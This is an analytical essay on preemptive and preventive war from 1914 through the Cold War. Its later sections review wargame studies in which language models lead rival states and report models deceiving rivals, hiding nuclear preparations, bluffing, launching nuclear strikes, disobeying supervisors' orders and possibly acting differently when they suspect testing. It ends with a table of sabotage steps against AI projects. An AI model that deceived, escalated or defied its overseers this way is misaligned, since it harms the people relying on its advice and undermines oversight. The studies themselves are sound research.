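*Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, contains the best-known count of preemptive wars. Reiter classed a war as preemptive if the attacker acted mainly because it believed it would soon be attacked. He found three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in June 1967.

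Richard Betts, another political scientist, discusses all three attacks in a 2003 essay also called *Striking First*, which is separate from the RAND study. He thinks preemption is rare because a state can seldom tell whether its rival is mobilising to attack or out of fear. Of the three, he considers only Israel's clearly justified. China feared that American forces would move against it once they reached its border, and Betts is almost certain that they would not have. An attack made out of mistaken fear still counts as preemption under Reiter's definition, which depends on what the attacker believed.

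Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, arrived at a much larger number because he counted preventive wars as well as preemptive ones. He used databases that record which states wanted to change the existing order and which were content with it. If a contented state attacked a discontented one, he counted the war as preemptive or preventive. His best estimate is that about 23 of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or 29 per cent, fit this description. The databases don't record how imminent a threat was, so he can't separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. If Reiter's count is roughly right, nearly all of Lindley's wars were preventive, though some may have been neither, since a contented state can also go to war to help an ally.

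Lindley also found that these attackers had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, which he takes as a sign of desperation. This seems to conflict with the theoretical result that a very unequal balance of power can be safe because the weaker side gains little by moving first. But his measure of power includes population and steel production, and a state weak by that measure may still have the better army when it attacks.

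Reiter's finding of only three preemptive wars in almost two centuries shows that preemption causes a small share of wars. The risk of preemption in a dangerous crisis could still be high, so the finding doesn't show that first-strike advantages are harmless. Preemption can happen only when a state fears an imminent attack and would gain by striking before it, and scholars have no agreed count of the crises that met those conditions. Three wars would imply a risk of 1 per cent per crisis if there were 300 such crises, but 30 per cent if there were only ten.

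### July 1914

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and within a week Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war too. The continental armies depended on reservists, who had to report for duty and travel to the border by rail, so a country that mobilised first would have more troops in place when the fighting started. *Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that exaggerated faith in attack made this head start seem decisive. Defenders in fact had the advantage, and a late start would have mattered much less than leaders feared.

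Their statements support him. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Germany's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria to mobilise on 30 July because every hour made the situation worse. The Prussian war minister, however, seemed content for Germany to mobilise two or three days after Russia, since it would still finish sooner.

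A head start is possible only if the other side doesn't notice and respond at once. Van Evera points out that leaders who expected to detect every preparation immediately would have had no reason to go first. Russian leaders didn't expect to, because in 1912 they had discovered that Austria had mobilised in the border province of Galicia without their intelligence service noticing. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, feared that Germany would mobilise secretly by calling up reservists with personal notices, and he apparently believed that Russia could also mobilise in secret. On 31 July 1914 the German ambassador amazed officials at the Russian foreign ministry by walking in with one of the red posters that announced Russia's mobilisation.

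Hidden arsenals kept the peace in the laboratory arms race because players couldn't tell when they were ahead. In 1914, fear of hidden preparations gave each side a reason to start its own before it had proof that the other had begun. Yet Russia told Germany and Austria about its partial mobilisation on 28 and 29 July, and Germany warned Russia that it would mobilise in response. Governments that cared only about surprise would not have done this. Van Evera concedes that there is little direct evidence of motives and that he has to infer them partly from circumstances.

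Fearon adds that military leaders' worries about going second became important only late in the crisis, and that striking first also had a political drawback. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Russia to look like the aggressor so that Britain might stay neutral. On 27 July he tried to convince the British foreign secretary that Germany was working for peace, an effort the historian Luigi Albertini considered deceptive. Wanting to look like the victim gave Germany a reason to wait, but it also had reason to hurry because its war plan required troops to surprise the Belgian fortress of Liège before the defenders were ready. For Germany, mobilisation therefore meant war almost at once.

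Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate in *New Light on 1914?* whether mobilisation timetables overwhelmed the diplomats. Trachtenberg doubts it, because the continental powers had given little thought to what a settlement might contain. He also argues that diplomacy can't be separated from the approach to the brink, since the danger of war is what makes states compromise. He agrees that Germany was thinking about preventive war but finds similar thinking elsewhere. On 30 July the French general Noël de Castelnau wrote that he had told the highest authorities they would never find a better strategic occasion, although he privately thought the army would be readier in a year.

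In the same exchange, the historian Stephen Schuker replies to Trachtenberg that in France and Russia such ideas were largely confined to soldiers, who had little political power. The political scientist Dale Copeland, also replying to Trachtenberg, argues that Germany preferred a continental war while it could still win one, and that France and Russia mobilised because they expected war within days. If Copeland is right, the war was preventive for Germany and preemptive for France and Russia. That would explain how first-strike fears could shape the last week of the crisis without causing it.

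### June 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force stationed there and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. All of this was public. Betts considers these moves, together with Arab leaders' threats, about the best circumstantial evidence of a coming attack that a government can expect.

Israel also had unusually strong reasons not to wait. The country was so narrow that an Arab offensive might have cut it in two, and matching the Arab armies required calling up so many reservists that the economy could not have sustained it for long. Schelling described the same problem for bombers on alert, which must eventually land. On 5 June Israel's air force destroyed most of Egypt's on the ground within hours. In the terms used earlier, F was very high, S was possibly fatal, and the value of peace fell every day the reservists stayed in uniform.

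Whether President Nasser intended to attack is less certain. American intelligence doubted it at the time and expected Israel to win whoever attacked first. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai had not proved that Nasser was about to attack. If Israeli leaders mainly feared that the blockade and the cost of mobilisation would weaken their position, the war was partly preventive. The evidence everyone could see was consistent with an attack, a bluff or a defensive deployment, so even the clearest of Reiter's three cases depends on a judgement about beliefs.

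### The preventive strike that did not occur

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought the United States should attack the Soviet Union immediately. He saw their rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, shows that this was not a fringe opinion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 1947 that offence would be the only general means of defence in atomic warfare. Supporters of striking first lost the argument under Truman and Eisenhower and again in the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962. Neither Truman nor Eisenhower would approve an unprovoked surprise attack, although Eisenhower was willing to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet bloc invaded Western Europe or was about to.

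Field considers this restraint a serious problem for game theory. He accepts von Neumann's reasoning as long as the players care only about themselves and a first strike has some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to retaliate. Under those conditions both sides should strike, the stronger to finish off its rival and the weaker because surprise is its best hope. On this view, the theory predicted a nuclear war throughout the Cold War, but none came. Field concludes that deterrence works only because people are not the purely self-interested calculators that the theory describes.

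His conclusion is too strong for the years in which both sides could retaliate. Having some chance of disarming the enemy isn't enough to create a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, the attacker would lose 1,000 if the enemy retaliated. A selfish player would therefore wait unless it was at least 96 per cent sure of success, even if an unanswered strike was worth five times as much as peace.

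Field's puzzle is harder to dismiss for the years before August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Until then it could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and its growth in power was easy to foresee. These conditions closely match those in the standard theory of preventive war, yet the United States did not attack. The Soviet army could have responded by overrunning Western Europe, and America at first had few bombs, so a strike might not have been decisive. Moral objections probably mattered too. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, mentions a strong American aversion to starting wars, but also cites the historian John Gaddis for the opposite view, that the United States has often started wars in response to looming threats.

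Betts points out how quickly the case for a preventive war can disappear. A navy secretary, a senator and an air force general all promoted an attack on the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, but Stalin died in 1953. In the 1960s, American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities, but within a decade China was a tacit ally. These examples show that a declining state can overestimate the danger of waiting, but they don't prove that waiting was safe, since advisers who recommended it could not have known when Stalin would die or how his successors would behave.

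### Two alarms in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already very bad because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he doubted the warning because the system was new and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

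The small number of missiles made a real attack much less likely, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was one in 10,000 and the chance of a malfunction was one in 1,000. Based on the alarm alone, the chance of a real attack would be about 9 per cent. If only one attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, and malfunctions typically looked like this one, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Petrov could reason this way because the Soviet Union had well over a thousand missile launchers, which five missiles could not destroy. An officer in a country with five launchers would have had much less reason to doubt the alarm. Large, survivable forces can therefore reduce the danger of false alarms by making small attacks implausible.

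Accounts differ on how close the world came to war that night. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and some specialists on Soviet forces think his superiors would have waited for confirmation from radar before acting. His judgement removed one source of pressure on them, but nobody knows what they would have done if he had judged differently.

The second alarm concerned Able Archer, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence had been running a programme called RYaN to look for signs of a surprise attack, such as lights burning late in government ministries. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, officers abroad sent alarming reports that they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. When officers are rewarded for finding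 signs of attack, they will report more of them regardless of what the enemy is doing.

During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. In the models of spiralling fear, an answering alert keeps a misunderstanding going, so his inaction may have helped. Both sides also had the kind of informant Szilard wanted governments to tolerate. Gordievsky told the British that Soviet leaders were afraid, and Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing for war.

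Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders expected an attack. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that they did not, but a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the danger might have been serious. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that the war scare is largely a myth. The higher alert shows that the exercise worried part of the Soviet military, but the alert could have been an ordinary precaution. Although Able Archer is good evidence that a defensive exercise can look threatening, it is weak evidence that the exercise nearly caused a war.

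### Bluffing and concealing strength

States have both overstated and understated their strength, as the models predict. Before their war in 1904, Japan understood the balance of forces much better than Russia did. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that Japan would have gained by correcting the Russians' mistake, but they had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. The advantage of striking first thus made it harder for Japan to avoid war by revealing its strength.

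The Soviet Union did the opposite in the late 1950s. After it launched the first satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap". Some forecasts gave the Soviet Union hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Photographs from Corona, the first successful American spy satellite programme, helped settle the question. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, and a month later a senior Pentagon official said publicly that the United States was far ahead.

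Khrushchev's bluff may have made the West more cautious for a few years. It also helped elect John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap and then expanded America's missile forces, leaving the Soviet Union further behind. Some historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the weakness revealed when the bluff was exposed.

Officials sometimes mislead their own government too. According to Trachtenberg, Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in meetings in July 1914 and sponsored newspaper articles about Russia's readiness, but let the foreign minister know through private channels how weak the army was. A rival who had read the articles or obtained the minutes would have learned more about what Sukhomlinov felt he had to say than about Russia's strength.

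### From Open Skies to inspectors at the factory gate

President Eisenhower proposed in July 1955 that the two superpowers exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. He presented this "Open Skies" proposal as protection against surprise attack. Khrushchev dismissed it as a way to spy. The terms were the same for both sides, but the Soviet Union would have given up far more secrets, including how few long-range bombers it had, because the United States was already an open society. The next year the United States began flying U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory without permission.

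In November 1958 experts from ten countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The Western delegations wanted a technical study of how to monitor bombers, missiles and other forces. The Soviet side wanted to combine inspection with political measures, such as troop cuts in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The conference ended after about six weeks without an agreement.

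Schelling gave several reasons why such talks are difficult, even when both sides would benefit. A narrow measure is easier to analyse than a broad one but more likely to favour one side, whereas the biases in a large package may cancel out. New discoveries can also upset the analysis. During the talks on banning nuclear tests, somebody worked out that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would be harder to detect. Protecting retaliatory forces against surprise attack might also cost more than an arms race, which makes such agreements hard to present as disarmament. The informal pause in testing that he praised lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed its tests in September 1961.

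Satellites soon did much of what Eisenhower had proposed, without requiring anyone's agreement. The first Corona photographs calmed American fears of a Soviet first strike, which made an American attack less necessary. But they also made such an attack more feasible by revealing where the few Soviet launchers were, at a time when those launchers were unprotected and slow to fire. These opposing effects show why Schelling could not decide whether to welcome such technology. The United States did not attack, which suggests that its leaders were not simply waiting for a good opportunity.

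By 1972 both superpowers had large forces that could survive an attack, and in their first arms control treaties they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from those satellites. Much closer inspection began only under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military exercises, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side send inspectors to the other's bases and station them permanently outside a missile factory. Inspectors could safely see these missiles because both sides were about to destroy them. In 1992 a group of Western and former Soviet-bloc countries signed a treaty that allowed the observation flights Eisenhower had wanted. The United States withdrew from it in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

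This sequence fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspection is easiest when it can't expose a state to a disarming strike. But the Soviet Union had secure forces for well over a decade before it accepted inspectors on its territory, so secure forces alone can't have been enough to make it accept them. Gorbachev's wish to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West explains the timing at least as well.

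### Why the long peace is hard to explain

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war since the Soviet test of 1949. This is encouraging, but 77 years is too short to tell a very small annual risk from a moderate one. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for the whole period. At 2 per cent a year, the chance would have been 21 per cent. Only annual risks of about 4 per cent or more look hard to reconcile with what happened.

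Counting crises doesn't solve the problem, because states choose which crises to enter. Suppose a threat of retaliation stops 90 out of 100 possible challengers. The ten who go ahead are likely to be the most determined, and perhaps eight of them fight. Anybody who studied only the crises would see the threat fail 80 per cent of the time, although it had prevented nine challenges out of ten. It is also possible to overstate the threat's effect, since some of the 90 may never have wanted to attack. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War after an American warning, which Betts treats as a success for deterrence. That is plausible, but Saddam Hussein could have had other reasons for holding them back.

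Peace between the major powers also has several possible causes, which are hard to separate. Mutually assured destruction developed in the same decades as stable alliances, a settled division of Europe and a generation of leaders who remembered the Second World War. The European great powers had kept the peace among themselves from 1871 to 1914 without nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons did not prevent all fighting, since the Soviet Union and China clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999. The American restraint of the late 1940s is especially hard to attribute to fear of retaliation, because it began before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

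## Simulated conflicts between language models

Some researchers have large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the leaders of rival states in a simulated crisis. Researchers can't rerun a historical crisis to find out what caused it, but they can run a simulated one many times while changing one condition. The models can also write out their reasons before each move. The results are direct evidence about how language models behave, which matters if governments take advice from them, but much weaker evidence about how governments behave.

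### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a simple game in which every player either attacks or does nothing in each period, and any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking a peaceful rival is best, followed by peace, then both attacking, then being attacked while doing nothing. In the notation used earlier, F > P > W > S, so a single period is a prisoner's dilemma. Peace can still make sense if it may last for many periods. In most versions the players did not know how many periods there would be, although the limit was always ten.

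Each of four models played 20 games of each of four versions, 320 games in all. The next table shows how many ended in war. The figures for individual models follow from the pooled results and comparisons that Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Two players | Three players | Two players who know the game lasts ten periods | Two players who can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
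| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Adding a third player raised the war rate by 16.3 percentage points, partly because there was one more player who might attack. GPT-5 Mini's two-player war rate of 75 per cent is the rate expected if each player independently attacked half the time. With three players attacking at that same rate, war would occur 87.5 per cent of the time. The same calculation for all four models raises the average war rate from 65 to about 71 per cent, which accounts for roughly a third of the observed increase. The rest suggests that the models became more willing to attack, which fits Powell's finding that peace is harder to guarantee among more powers.

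When the players knew that the game would last ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. Several models reasoned backwards from the last period, when an attack could not lead to later losses, and concluded that they should attack at once. The same kind of reasoning makes Schelling's game, in which players take turns, safe only because the last player prefers peace to a surprise attack.

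The timing of the wars does not support Chupilkin's explanation that signalling and reciprocity lowered the war rate when players could send messages. Players could read a message only in the period after their rival sent it. In the two-player games of unknown length, 51 of the 52 wars without messages and 33 of the 34 wars with them began in the first period, before anyone had read a message. The models may have started fewer wars because they expected to be able to talk later, or because the mention of a public channel made the game sound cooperative. In either case, the lower war rate is not evidence that cheap talk revealed anyone's intentions.

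The rules of attack were the same in every version, but the number of attackers changed. Both players attacked in 27 of the 52 baseline wars and in 52 of the 80 wars with a known end. More than one player attacked in 51 of the 65 three-player wars. With messages, both players attacked in only 7 of 34 wars, so in most of them one player attacked and the other did not. This is roughly what we would expect if each player had simply become less likely to attack.

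### Precautionary reasons for attacking

Before its first move in one game, GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which describes the preemptive incentive, W − S. Sonnet more often wrote that it would do nothing to test whether the two sides could cooperate. Chupilkin sorted these private explanations by recurring phrases. He classed 27.9 per cent of them as precautionary or preemptive in the baseline, compared with 34.4 per cent with three players.

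These percentages mostly describe the games that stayed peaceful, because a two-player game that lasts ten periods produces 20 explanations, while one that ends in the first period produces two. Unlike the Japanese experiments with one working button, this prisoner's dilemma also can't separate fear from temptation as motives. Chupilkin warns that a model's explanation is text generated under instructions, so it may not describe what determined the choice.

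GPT-5 sometimes proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance. This rule would have removed the advantage of surprise if both sides had followed it, but nothing enforced it. In almost half of its public messages, GPT-5 argued openly for attacking or striking first, so its honesty often gave its rival a good reason to attack too.

### A nuclear crisis in which models could lie

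Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, designed a longer crisis for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), partly to study deception. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. One power had more warheads and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total.

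Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action that could differ from it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, with diplomacy and conventional war in between. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne assigned each one a number from −95 to 1,000. He counted a signal as honest if the action was within 50 points of it. The wins in the next table exclude games that models played against themselves.

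| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Payne describes Claude as a calculating hawk that built trust at low levels of conflict and exploited it at higher ones. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time below 200 points, but 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 usually signalled and showed restraint when there was no deadline, and its rivals learned that they could safely escalate. Gemini was unpredictable at every level and wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool.

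The measure of honesty exaggerates Claude's change of behaviour. All the steps of conventional conflict lie between 3 and 100, so a model that announced a border probe (50) and then struck deep into enemy territory (90) counts as honest, whereas one that announced a forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) and then tested one (250) does not. Payne also sorted the turns by the action taken, and a high action is more likely than a low one to exceed whatever the model announced. Still, Claude's own text is evidence of some intent to deceive. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary Payne wrote for his university, quotes Claude explaining that a dramatic escalation would exploit its rival's expectation of restraint.

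The paper is also unclear about what a false signal could achieve. One appendix describes signals as communication within a turn, but the detailed rules say that a model saw its rival's signal only on the next turn, along with the rival's action. Under those rules, a lie could affect a model's reputation but could not help the surprise attack it concealed. In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled a limited nuclear campaign and chose that campaign, but a random accident in the simulation turned it into all-out nuclear war. The paper presents GPT-5.2 as building a reputation for restraint, signalling a limited campaign and then launching all-out war.

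Such accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. They raised an action at the nuclear level by one to three steps, and only the side responsible knew this was unintended. No model told its rival about an accident, although the prompts invited models to consider doing so. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, much like the groups in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model that mistake peaceful moves for attacks. An honest explanation might not have helped, because a deliberate attacker could have given the same one.

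### What deadlines changed

Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 changed most between the two, as the highest level it reached in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. It had reasoned that it was behind, had no later turn to recover and would otherwise certainly lose.

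Payne argues that training had given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which time pressure could overcome. That is plausible, but the deadline games also had different stories and stakes. In one, a leader was warned that defeat would mean the destruction of the regime. In another, whoever held more land on the last turn won the whole prize. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from these differences.

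In the scenario closest to Schelling's armed burglar, each side was told that the other was preparing a nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game. In another game, against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions because the intelligence it had was uncertain. It later wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike. These were single games, so they show that the same warning can produce opposite responses, but not how often this happens.

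No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession. The scoring gave them a strong reason not to. Each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained land in proportion to the gap between the two steps, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore moved a model closer to defeat, and lives lost did not affect the score. Threats worked poorly. Of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", only 27 per cent were followed by a de-escalation by the rival on the next turn.

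### Does 95 per cent mean nuclear threats or nuclear use?

Accounts differ on what the best-known figure from Payne's study, 95 per cent, measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it in the headline for signalling, which includes threats and alerts, but also quotes Payne using it for the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

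The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. It also reports that at least one side reached 450 points or more, which Payne labels tactical use, in 95 per cent of games. The second figure is too broad a measure of nuclear use, because two of the steps above 450, at 850 and 950 points, are threats to destroy cities. A model could jump straight to one of them without firing a nuclear weapon, and the paper mentions three strategic threats that came before any nuclear use. Accidents may also have pushed some actions past the 450-point threshold.

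The share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower than 95 per cent, though the published totals don't show by how much. All-out nuclear war happened in only three games, twice because of an accident and once because Gemini chose it.

### Hidden silos and a successful bluff

In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) designed a game in which a false message can mislead a rival before it acts. Fifteen newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches on a small map that hid most of the enemy's forces. A side wins if it alone launches a nuclear weapon, and both lose if they launch in the same turn. To launch, a side needs a missile silo, enough uranium and knowledge of where the enemy's base is.

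Nuclear launches decided 46 of the matches, and in each of these only the winner launched. Ricci notes that no loser launched preemptively, but this is weak evidence of restraint. A side that was able to launch could expect to win by doing so, whether or not it feared an attack, and the losers had no warning that one was coming.

The messages fit the theory's prediction that players hide their preparations when the first striker wins. Models mentioned anything nuclear in only 14 per cent of the turns in which they built a silo, but they announced tank production 41 per cent of the time. In 36 per cent of the silo turns, they sent a calm message, for instance about their economy. Ricci found these patterns by searching for keywords and warns that they don't prove a motive, since a model may have forgotten to mention the silo.

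One false claim did bring peace, when DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a launch and offered a draw. By Ricci's figures DeepSeek had 24, but GLM 5.2 believed the threat and accepted. That was the only one of 14 peace offers to succeed. Models also accepted just 3 of 46 ceasefires. Ceasefires had a commitment problem because they stopped tanks but not nuclear launches, so accepting one gave the rival time to finish its weapon without facing a tank attack.

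*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports much higher rates of dishonesty in a game about sustainability. Agents announced what they would do on the next turn, and 44 per cent of the announcements were false even when the rules did not permit lying. When the rules permitted it, 65 per cent were false. Some agents may have changed plans before acting, so a false announcement is not always a lie. But most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another, which is harder to explain as a change of plan.

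### Earlier studies and comparisons with people

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run several invented nations, with options that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a predictable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which 12 later models behaved similarly. Better reasoning did not reduce the danger, and some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

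In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people more directly by giving models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their answers. Lamparth's game had no nuclear options and Payne's had no human players, so neither study shows whether experts would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models in Payne's crises.

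*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use when models were asked for a single decision. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, chose among five responses in 76 written crises, with different countries in the leading role. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of the difference from Payne's result comes from counting games rather than decisions. His games contained about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest may come from the rules, because the models in the benchmark had no opponent to beat or score to protect.

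Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Payne's conclusions about each model rest on 12 games against rivals and one against itself, usually with a single game for each pairing and scenario. With answers this variable, some of the differences he found could be due to chance.

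### An attack without retaliation

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests nine models in a scenario where only one side has nuclear weapons, so an attack is certain to succeed and the victim can't retaliate. The models advise the armed side on the last turn of a contest for resources. According to the prompt, that side's leaders expect to win. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality.

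GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when its side was already winning and had no need to attack. When its side was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a separate test of the same situation, using the same English prompt, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The language doesn't change the payoffs, so payoffs alone can't explain what the model did.

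GPT-5.2's behaviour here looks very different from its restraint in Payne's open-ended crises. Fear of retaliation may explain the difference, but the two tests also differ in length, wording and scoring. None of these studies repeated one game and changed only whether the victim could strike back, which would be a better test of mutually assured destruction.

### Why results change from game to game

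Models that seem aggressive in one game can seem peaceful in another. Sonnet never fought in Chupilkin's basic game, but Claude Sonnet 4 escalated relentlessly in Payne's crises without a deadline. GPT-5 fought in 96 per cent of Chupilkin's games, but GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in those same crises of Payne's. The two studies used different model versions, but they also used different rules and wording, which seem at least as likely to explain the results as a fixed tendency in each model.

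Prompts can strongly affect how models behave in these simulations. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion, and emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation. The prompt in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tells each model that points are the only measure of its nation's performance. A model that sacrifices peace for points under such a prompt may just be following instructions.

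The language models' training data also includes a great deal of strategic theory. In Chupilkin's game they used terms such as "backward induction", and in Payne's they discussed escalation ladders and the value of seeming irrational. When their behaviour matches the formal models, they may be applying theory from their training data, so the match is not independent evidence that the theory describes people or states. The theory may still predict what a language model would advise a government to do.

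Newer models often suspect that they are being tested, which may also change how they act. Touchent called the task an academic board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A model might treat a launch in such a game as harmless and give more cautious advice in a real crisis, or it might behave well only because it thinks researchers are watching. Developers have since released successors to the models Payne tested, and his results may not hold for them.

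## Policy analyses of rival states building advanced AI

In those simulations, language models played the leaders of rival states. Real states are competing to build more powerful models, and some analysts think this competition could lead to an attack. They worry most about *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the first state to build it could dominate the rest, finishing first would be very valuable. But finishing first differs from striking first, because rivals may have months or years to interfere with an AI project before it succeeds. This makes the competition more like the secret weapons programmes in Debs and Monteiro's model than like Schelling's burglar or mutually assured destruction.

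### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals will deter one another by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that builds superintelligence could use it to subdue its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects this should not make an all-out attempt to build superintelligence.

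They think this situation already exists, because large AI projects are easy to damage. Nobody can reliably defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. A rival could also start with much milder measures and escalate.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on staff and buildings |
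| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly degrading its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling data centres or their power plants |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

The threat can deter only if rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, as the main warning sign. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that each work 100 times as fast as a person. Even a tenfold speedup in progress would fit a decade of development into a year.

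Each side must also know that the other is ready to sabotage, and why. Otherwise it might mistake a limited cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to discuss the steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They compare this last measure to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences to keep both superpowers vulnerable.

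### Prevention rather than retaliation

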